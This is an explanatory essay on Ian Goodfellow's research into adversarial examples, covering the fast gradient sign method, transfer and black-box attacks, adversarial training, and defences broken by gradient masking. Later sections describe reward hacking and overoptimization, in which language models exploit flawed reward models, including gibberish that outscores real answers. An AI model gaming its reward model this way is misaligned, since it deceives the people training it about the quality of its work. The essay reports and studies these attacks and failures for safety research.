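# Ian Goodfellow's influence on adversarial robustness in AI safety research

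## What did Goodfellow discover about adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs on such inputs. Both matter to AI safety because a system can pass every ordinary test and still fail when someone searches for an input that breaks it. Ian Goodfellow, an American computer scientist born in 1987, helped found the study of adversarial examples. In a 2017 talk, he connected them with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

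Goodfellow is best known for inventing the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn to produce realistic images by competing. He took his doctorate at the Université de Montréal, joined Google Brain, moved to OpenAI in March 2016 and returned to Google a year later. Apple hired him in 2019 as a director of machine learning. He resigned in April 2022 over its return-to-office plan and that July announced a move to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as The Decoder reported in *Apple's office policy drives a leading AI researcher to Google's Deepmind* (2022). Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (October 2025) still listed him as a contributor.

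### The panda and the gibbon

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, millions of numbers that are set by training. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. Training uses this gradient to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the picture to increase the loss, making the classifier more wrong.

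In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every input value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Goodfellow noted in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the data science site KDnuggets, that the change, which researchers call a perturbation, is too small to survive in the published figure.

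Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Goodfellow, had already found adversarial examples for every network they studied in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They described the examples as low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling would hardly ever hit. Early guesses at the cause blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, but the 2014 paper argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

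### Many small pushes in the same direction

The argument starts with the simplest classifier there is. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so its score for an input x is w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the new score is w·x + w·η. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. (The inputs within that limit form a norm ball around x.) The most damaging choice is to raise an input by ε wherever its weight is positive and lower it by ε wherever its weight is negative:

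η = ε·sign(w)

Each input's change now moves the score in the same direction, by ε times the size of that input's weight. If the n weights have average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. The shift grows in proportion to n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

For example, a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. If ε = 0.007, as for the panda, and the average weight size is 0.01, the matched perturbation shifts the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In a two-class model that turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, a shift of that size can raise the probability of the wrong class from under 1% to over 99%.

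Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score. If a coin flip decides the sign of each change, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the expected shift is zero. The typical shift grows only with the square root of n, which is about 388 here, so it is 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03. The attacker's perturbation therefore shifts the score hundreds of times as much as equally faint noise, which is why a classifier can be quite steady under camera noise and still be easy to attack.

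Deep networks are not linear models, and the paper needed a second step to reach them. Its claim was that designers build networks from nearly linear parts on purpose, because such parts are easier to train. If a network behaves roughly linearly around a given input, an attacker can treat it as linear there and use the gradient in place of the weights:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters, x the input, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. This formula is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, which standard training software already performs, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a computationally intensive search for each image. The method is exact for a two-class linear model. One such model had a 1.6% error rate when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and a 99% error rate on the attacked digits.

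Deeper models did little better. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for networks with no defence:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear, one score per class) | MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout (deep) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout (deep) | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

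The maxout network, which Goodfellow helped introduce in 2013, misclassifies about 1% of clean digits. The perturbations in the table are much larger than the one added to the panda image. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from white to black, so people can see the change, but they still read the digits easily. The confidence figures are perhaps more worrying, because users have no warning of an error when the network gives a wrong answer with very high confidence.

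The success of such a crude attack supports the linear account, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues. The paper also reports a test on radial basis function (RBF) networks, which are far from linear because they respond strongly only near particular points. Under attack, a shallow RBF network still misread 55.4% of the digits, but it lost most of its confidence when it was fooled. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and his co-authors tried to train deep versions that could resist attack, these had high error even on the training data. If the linear account is right, making networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable. Some obvious remedies failed. Averaging twelve separately trained networks still left a 91.1% error rate under attack, and training on random noise barely changed the error rate. Training on the attacks worked better and became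 Goodfellow's main contribution to defence.

### Why one attack fools many models

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools others. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. When they tested examples built against one network on others, error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair. Between two deep networks of similar design, the rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Examples still transferred when the second network was trained on a separate half of the data.

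The linear account offers an explanation for why different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples and agree on the wrong label. On this account, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point where it lands. Any large enough perturbation that lines up well enough with the gradient will work, so the bad inputs fill broad regions. Models that learn the same task also tend to end up with similar weights, so a direction that is bad for one tends to be bad for the next. The idea of pockets has difficulty explaining these shared errors, because if each network's errors came from its own irregular curves, there would be no reason for two networks to err in the same places.

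"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) tested this by giving two simpler models examples made for a deep maxout network. When the maxout network and the simpler model were both wrong, the linear softmax model chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. So the deep network's mistakes look a good deal like a linear model's. Linearity alone would not lead one to expect the RBF network to agree in more than half the cases, unless it too is partly linear, as Goodfellow and his coauthors suggested. They conceded that their hypothesis did not cover every error that transferred between models.

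An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still attack it by training a substitute, making adversarial examples against the substitute, and sending them to the real target. The attack works better with more substitutes. Goodfellow's printed lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) presents an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which attackers made images against four networks and tried them on a fifth. The fifth network classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which of the five was left out.

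### Who was first

Goodfellow did not discover adversarial examples. He credits Christian Szegedy with the finding that made deep learning researchers pay attention to them, and says his first written record of that work is a 2012 email from his doctoral supervisor, Yoshua Bengio. He also says that Battista Biggio and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on neural networks at about the same time and published earlier in 2013; Szegedy's paper appeared late that year. His list of defences includes older work, such as a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, but he regards securing the simpler "convex" models they studied as a very different problem from securing neural networks.

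Goodfellow does claim to have "personally coined" the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper. Biggio and Fabio Roli have objected to histories that start the subject with deep learning, and the dates support them, since people were studying attackers who adapt to a classifier nine years before anyone used the term. It seems fair to credit Biggio's and Szegedy's groups with the attack on neural networks, and Goodfellow and his two 2014 co-authors with the linear explanation and the computationally light method that came out of it. The explanation has since been disputed more than the method.

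### Was the linear account right?

Later evidence only partly supports Goodfellow's claim that linearity explains adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim directly. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The paper argued that if the claim were true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but they did not. The path from one to the other also showed significantly more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. The paper concluded that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account.

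That seems to refute the strict version. It weakens a looser version less, because the network's output can rise steadily along a path that crosses many boundaries if the slope changes little from one region to the next. Goodfellow had published some evidence for the looser version, a plot in which the network's raw scores changed almost linearly as he added more of a perturbation to a picture of a car. But the linear stretches he described were far from the data, and the perturbations that matter most are small.

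In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to features of the data that predict the correct label but that humans do not use. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not stop it from relying on these features, and an attacker can alter them without a person noticing. This explanation fills a gap in the linear account, which explains how small changes add up but not, for the most part, why the weights point where they do. It would also explain transfer, because models that learn from similar data would pick up the same features. Both accounts could be true of the same network.

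A more recent rival explanation comes from interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Researchers in this field think that networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then have to share directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. An attacker might exploit this by changing many features a little at once, so that the spillover adds up to a false signal. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this idea on synthetic models and image classifiers. The accumulation of small overlaps resembles the sum in the 2014 paper, but it happens among the network's internal features.

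Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the primary one. In toy models they could change robustness by changing superposition, and change superposition by training for robustness. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that training for robustness changes superposition. This doesn't show that superposition causes the weakness, so for realistic networks the causal claim is still mostly a conjecture.

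If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attack should reduce it, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that this does not always happen. Networks trained this way used more features on simple tasks, where they had capacity to spare, and fewer on harder tasks, where capacity was tighter. The relation between superposition and robustness seems to depend on the network's capacity, which complicates any theory that makes superposition the single cause of vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis themselves say that the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

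### Dropping the small change

These explanations all concern tiny changes to natural images, because that is what "adversarial examples" meant in 2013. Goodfellow later came to think this definition was too narrow. In a 2017 OpenAI blog post, he and his co-authors defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Under this definition, the change doesn't have to be small, and the input doesn't have to be an altered version of an original.

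Goodfellow defended the wording a year later. The definition judges a model by correct behaviour, and human perception is only a stand-in for that, since people fall for optical illusions too. An input can also count as adversarial if the attack fails. Otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and no one could use it to compare two defences. He said researchers used small perturbations mainly to make labelling easier, because a picture that has barely changed keeps its old label and nobody has to be paid to check it. He would have preferred to test models on every possible input if there had been a way to label them all. As an example of the wider sense, he gave a photograph he had taken on his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had altered no pixels, but the photograph met his definition because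 he had gone looking for a strange setting that would fool the model.

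## Why did Goodfellow say that alignment needs robustness, and do reward models bear him out?

At a workshop on aligned AI during the NIPS machine learning conference, Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, told researchers that if they wanted alignment to guarantee safety, they would probably have to solve adversarial robustness first. His slides give the reasons in fragments, which fit together like this:

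1. Alignment means learning and respecting human preferences. Ordinary classifiers already attempt this on a small scale. An object recogniser models how people prefer to categorise images, and a sentiment classifier models how they prefer to categorise sentences.
2. Searching for a high score breaks these models. A computer that looks for the input an image classifier rates most highly as "airplane" finds nonsense, and classifiers are often more confident about such inputs than about real photographs they get right.
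3. An agent that maximises a learned reward carries out the same kind of search, because training pushes it towards whatever the model of human preferences scores highest.
4. A high-level plan for safety fails if its low-level parts are not robust.

Goodfellow was responding to what was then a new method, training agents on human feedback instead of hand-written rewards. One OpenAI system had learned to do a backflip this way, and Goodfellow accepted that the method worked. It made reinforcement learning (training by reward) more like supervised learning (training on labelled examples). But people kept finding adversarial examples in supervised learning, so he questioned whether the change would make agents robust.

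High confidence in wrong answers also undermines a possible safeguard. Some alignment proposals rely on the agent deferring to people when it is unsure what they want. If the agent is most confident on the inputs it gets most wrong, it will not defer when it most needs to.

Goodfellow also didn't think it would be easy to settle for less than maximising. An agent could instead copy things that people have liked before, but image generators show that even this is hard. He joked that one of them had learned that humans think cats are "furry animals accompanied by floating symbols", presumably because so many cat pictures have captions.

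Goodfellow hedged the claim heavily and spent a whole slide on its "if" clause. Alignment might not be the best route to safety, since people disagree about values and some have bad ones. It also requires a model of something nobody can write down, and a principle such as "have little impact" or "do only what can be undone" might be easier to specify. Alignment might not be necessary either, because people manage to cooperate without being fully aligned. His argument therefore applies only to those who want alignment to guarantee safety.

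The third step is the most open to doubt. In his slides, Goodfellow put reward-maximising and adversarial attack in "exactly the same situation", but an attacker and an agent in training may search in different places. He seems to have seen this gap, because he closed by saying that small perturbations inside a norm ball "are not the real problem" and advising alignment researchers to study the inputs that reward-maximisers will visit.

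### An older worry and a changing view

Amodei, Olah and colleagues had already raised the worry about learned rewards in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wrote that a machine learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because training favours any flaw that yields a high score. They warned that a reward learned by a neural network could have absurdly high values in some direction that nobody had checked. They cited Goodfellow's 2014 paper on adversarial examples when describing this weakness and when suggesting adversarial training as a possible remedy. They also compared another of their remedies to his generative adversarial networks and thanked him for discussions.

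Amodei and colleagues gave the problem a smaller place than Goodfellow did, however. They listed learned concepts that can be exploited as one of six sources of reward hacking, their term for getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and a more robust image classifier would not prevent that. They said that resistance to adversarial examples would deal with only some of these failures. Goodfellow added the claim that robustness probably has to come first.

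Goodfellow's view of what adversarial examples show changed between 2017 and 2019. In January 2017 he told Conn (2017), in *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah*, that research on fooling models and protecting them offered "a concrete path" to studying hard problems of AI control. In a 2019 interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ian Goodfellow*, he said he had once thought that adversarial examples revealed a big problem with machine learning, a gap between models and people that researchers should close. He now saw them more as a security liability than as proof of something wrong with machine learning that isn't also wrong with humans.

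He had also lost some of his hope that robustness would improve models in general. Training on weak attacks had made handwritten-digit classifiers more accurate on clean digits too, but this gain had not held up on other data or against stronger attacks, where "you tend to have to give something up". The 2017 argument still holds, since it requires only that models fail under search, whether or not people would too. But if robustness requires giving something up, developers have a reason to put it off.

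### What happens when a model chases a learned reward

Reward models offer a direct test of the argument. Developers need them because they cannot ask a person to judge every output. In Conn's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), Amodei said they need a "cheaper proxy that predicts whether a human is happy".

To make one, they show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then train a model to give each response a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

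P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function. If response A scores two points more than B, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 88% of the time. The developers then train a language model to write responses with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model moves too far from the original. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ.

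Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimizing against a reward model goes too far. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then raised the proxy's score using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked how the gold score changed. Best-of-n sampling means generating n responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest.

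In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero at the start. Roughly, α describes how much early optimisation improves true quality, and β how fast that benefit wears off. Setting the slope to zero shows that R peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Once R falls below zero, the responses are worse than with no optimisation, although the proxy scores them more highly than ever.

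Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. That is a modest extrapolation in KL divergence, which rises only from about 6 to about 10. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

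The models were from the GPT-3 era, so the numbers are dated, but the shape of the curve has held up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the study as its closest empirical precedent. Gao and colleagues cite two papers that Goodfellow co-wrote, but only as work in a closely related field. Their experiment parallels his argument, but its design came from other sources.

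### Is this an attack or an ordinary mistake?

A falling gold score doesn't prove that anything like an attack took place. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus random noise. Picking the highest-scoring response then partly selects for lucky noise, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of true quality. Quality still rises, though, so Gao and colleagues needed another explanation for the fall. They thought the main one was that optimisation produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. They did not think their models were capable of actively manipulating the proxy, and warned that the curves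 might not hold for models that were.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also counts against reading the curve as an attack. These algorithms train a language model on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted their results too, so the decline appears even without a second model to fool.

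This doesn't weaken Goodfellow's argument much, because the argument requires a search that finds bad inputs but doesn't require anyone to intend that result. It is a bigger problem for his argument if ordinary training rarely finds such inputs.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to attack a target reward model. The attacker earns reward for responses that the target scores highly but a second reward model scores low, since these are likely to be bad. For comparison, the researchers over-trained another language model on the target's score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a synthetic test, the attacker fooled the target on all 128 new prompts, while the over-trained model did so on under 8%. In tests with three leading reward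 models and human judges, the attacker succeeded 79% to 100% of the time and the over-trained model 18% to 24%. Many of the over-trained model's responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

So "exactly the same situation" was too strong. An attacker looks for bad inputs that score highly, while a reward-maximiser only has to score highly, which it can often do with good answers.

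But the bad inputs do exist, and optimizing for the score alone can find them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They trained a language model to raise its score, with no penalty for drifting or for unreadable text. The resulting gibberish scored 43.8 on average, against 17.5 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. All 800 responses from their stronger attack scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so strangeness alone does not explain the high scores. This resembles the "airplane" result, with a reward model in place of an image classifier.

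*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which cites Goodfellow's 2014 paper, points out that an agent can give its reward model only the inputs it can bring about in its environment. This is a much greater obstacle for a robot, which would need to arrange physical objects into a misleading scene, than for a chatbot, whose text goes straight to the reward model.

Developers can keep the search short, and there is a mathematical case for doing so. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that if an agent may adopt any behaviour, no proxy is safe from hacking except in trivial cases, and concludes that developers must restrict either the behaviour or the optimisation. But restraint also limits improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early and brought no better quality at a given distance from the starting model,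 although they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. The objection that search is limited therefore fairly describes careful training today, but it weakens as developers push for more from the same reward model.

### How far the repairs held

A reward model can fail even when no one searches for inputs that fool it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the questions and answers in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing sentences and putting quotation marks around text. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the harsher changes. In the original mathematics questions, every correct answer put its result in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over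 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues take their definition of robustness partly from Goodfellow's 2014 paper, and cite it again among the training methods they build on. Their repair penalises a reward model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. They tested it on a model of their own:

| Type of question | Standard training: original / altered | With the repair: original / altered |
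|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

The repair helped with changes the model had not seen in training, and when the researchers used the repaired model to select responses, an AI judge preferred them in up to 59% of comparisons. On hard chat questions, the gap between accuracy on the original and altered versions roughly halved, but more than half of that reduction came from the model doing worse on the originals. On safety questions, the repaired model was less accurate on both the original and altered versions.

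Adv-RM goes further by training on attacks. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attacker's responses to the training data as examples of bad answers, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds the attacker no longer succeeded. Language models trained on the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before quality fell. Bukharin and colleagues credit Amodei and colleagues with proposing adversarial training of reward models in 2016, so the link to Goodfellow is indirect.

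In the synthetic test, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality began to decline later. Adding more attack examples made results worse, probably because the examples were too alike. The process took three times the computing power of standard training. It can also miss any response that both reward models wrongly score highly. A model that withstands the attack used in its training may still fail against a different one, such as a search that doesn't keep the text readable.

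Research in 2026 has continued to find weaknesses in reward models. *HARVE* (2026) reports severe failures in eight reward models on certain kinds of reward hacking, and offers a repair that edits the final scoring step without retraining. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and alter how the language model learns from it. They calculate the smallest error in the reward model that would make training encourage a bad response it should discourage. Their method reduced reward hacking and beat the alternatives in most tests. Both methods are improvements, but neither provides the guarantee that Goodfellow was talking about.

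### Weak helpers and weak systems

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research non-profit FAR AI, considers which failures matter most if no model is fully robust. Most alignment plans use helper AI systems, such as reward models, to train or check the main system that will act in the world. FAR AI was more worried about weak helpers than about a weak main system, because a main system that learns to exploit its helper may end up misaligned while appearing to do well. This argument parallels Goodfellow's, though FAR AI does not credit the idea to his talk, and it usefully narrows his claim by placing the greatest need for robustness in the models that supply the training signal.

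The danger then depends on how a plan uses its helper. FAR AI rated the risk as high for training on a learned reward, since the main system gains directly from any flaw in the reward model. It rated the risk as low to medium for imitating human examples, where there is no score to inflate, and for tools that only inspect a finished system. Inspection still carries some risk because a company that fails an expensive model once will probably adjust it and test again, which gives the model several chances to get past the same check.

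These ratings were subjective, as were FAR AI's odds of a solution. It gave a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that someone does so afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever does, so it preferred plans that could tolerate weak helpers. For example, developers could use several independent helpers of different kinds, or keep the main system from querying those that only check it. Such plans challenge the "first" in Goodfellow's claim because they can survive the failure of some parts, so not every part needs to be robust.

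FAR AI argued that a main system that is aligned but still exploitable would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could find and fix its own weaknesses. That seems right when nobody is trying to trick it. But FAR AI also expected a highly capable system to attract well-resourced attackers such as nation states, and the system's good intentions would do little to prevent harm if those attackers could fool it.

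How robust a reward model needs to be may depend on how bad its errors are. FAR AI imagined a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving, takes away 10 for a crash, and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block whenever someone has put misleading stickers on the road signs. An attacker could make the car drive in circles but not crash. Guaranteeing against catastrophe might therefore require preventing only the worst mistakes, which is less demanding than getting every input right.

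## Can training on the worst inputs make a model reliable?

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current version. Szegedy's group had already tried mixing such examples with clean ones. With the cheaper fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could attack the training images afresh each time the network changed. They trained the network to minimise this loss:

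½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The training loss is an equal mix of the ordinary loss on a clean image and the loss on an attacked copy, which keeps the correct label y. The equal split was Goodfellow and his coauthors' initial guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't look for a better one.

Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. But when the trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. It had also learned to resist one particular attack, and Goodfellow said in his 2018 lecture that other attacks broke it by using more computation.

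### Training against a stronger attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise goal:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, δ is the perturbation, S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use (here a norm ball), and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization finds the most damaging allowed perturbation for each image. The outer minimization adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss on the perturbed images. If the loss at the true maximum is small for every image, no attack within S can succeed.

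Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point in the norm ball and takes small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, returning to the nearest point in the ball whenever a step leaves it. For several images, they ran the attack from 100,000 starting points and reached similar losses every time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that gradient-based attacks will rarely find inputs with much higher loss.

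The outer step is ordinary training on the perturbed images. This shortcut works for smooth functions because, by Danskin's theorem from optimisation theory, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, but in practice the loss fell steadily.

Mądry and colleagues cite Goodfellow's 2014 paper for the norm ball and for the fast gradient sign method, which they treat as a one-step attempt to find the inner maximum. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to land near the worst point. When ε is large, one step produces such a narrow set of examples that the network learns to handle only those. The networks they trained this way had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

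With multi-step training, they got these results against an attacker with full access to the network:

| Images | ε | Accuracy with no attack | One-step attack | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The digits result was a large advance. Robustness was much harder to achieve on the photographs, and training for it lowered accuracy on clean photographs, which was 95.2% with ordinary training. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against the strong attack sometimes failed to learn the task and predicted the same class for every image.

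### Defences that only hid the gradient

Two of the defences that seemed to improve on these results had Goodfellow as a co-author. Both failed in 2018.

Thermometer encoding came directly from Goodfellow's argument that adversarial examples work because networks respond too linearly, and it was designed to reduce that linearity. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

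*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cut those figures to 0% and 30%. The combined defence was therefore worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy under the paper's attacks.

The problem was gradient masking. Thermometer encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the usual attack, which follows the gradient, stalls. The network's mistakes all remain, and the attacker only needs another way to find them. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work.

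The original results had contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut the accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can always use examples made for another network, so the direct attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much, and it must have been getting stuck.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially, but they could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for their adversarial training.

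In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow added a penalty to adversarial training. It pushed the network to give a clean image and its attacked copy similar logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Goodfellow presented logit pairing as the state of the art in a lecture that June.

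A month later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the accuracy to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their attack also made the network output the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. They needed no new technique. The published evaluation code ran the attack for 20 steps, and accuracy already dropped significantly when they ran it for 100. Logit pairing had made the loss bumpier around each image, which slowed the attack without stopping it. However, Kannan and his co-authors said their 27.9% came from different, unreleased models, so the two figures may not describe the same network.

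Because of these failures, researchers now expect a defence to face an adaptive attacker, someone who studies the finished defence and designs an attack for it. Goodfellow had warned in the lecture that accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because a smarter attack could lower it.

### Was the norm ball the right test?

Even a defence that survives adaptive attacks may protect against the wrong thing. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, criticised more than fifty papers for testing security with small changes to randomly chosen images. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make an undetectable change, and found no convincing case. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind, and someone who wants a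 self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

They then tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had broken within its norm ball. Changing only background pixels, which left each digit perfectly readable, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line at random across a digit required no knowledge of the network and typically caused an error within about six tries.

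An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the "test set attack", and many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. In the CIFAR-10 results above, adversarial training raised the error rate on these images from 4.8% to 12.7%.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of this and said so in the paper. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet it nearly always fools an undefended network. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science.

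He agreed on the main point. In his lecture, he called the norm ball a "toy game" and concluded that "Defenses do not generalize out of the norm ball". He had hoped that some simple idea would solve the toy problem and also work on inputs that are harder to label, but the best results came from training directly on the quantity that the test measured. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, have the same limit because each proof covers only one kind of norm ball. Goodfellow thought indirect methods might generalise better. One example is label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain.

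Later work on images supports this pessimism. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, report that the best method on a benchmark of many kinds of attack was only 3.3% accurate against the worst of them. They doubt that any single model will withstand every attack people invent, and they want developers to plan to update deployed models quickly when a new attack appears.

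### From image errors to catastrophes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, cared about worst cases for a different reason. In February 2018 he argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful AI system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage before anyone could correct it. He considered this problem one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

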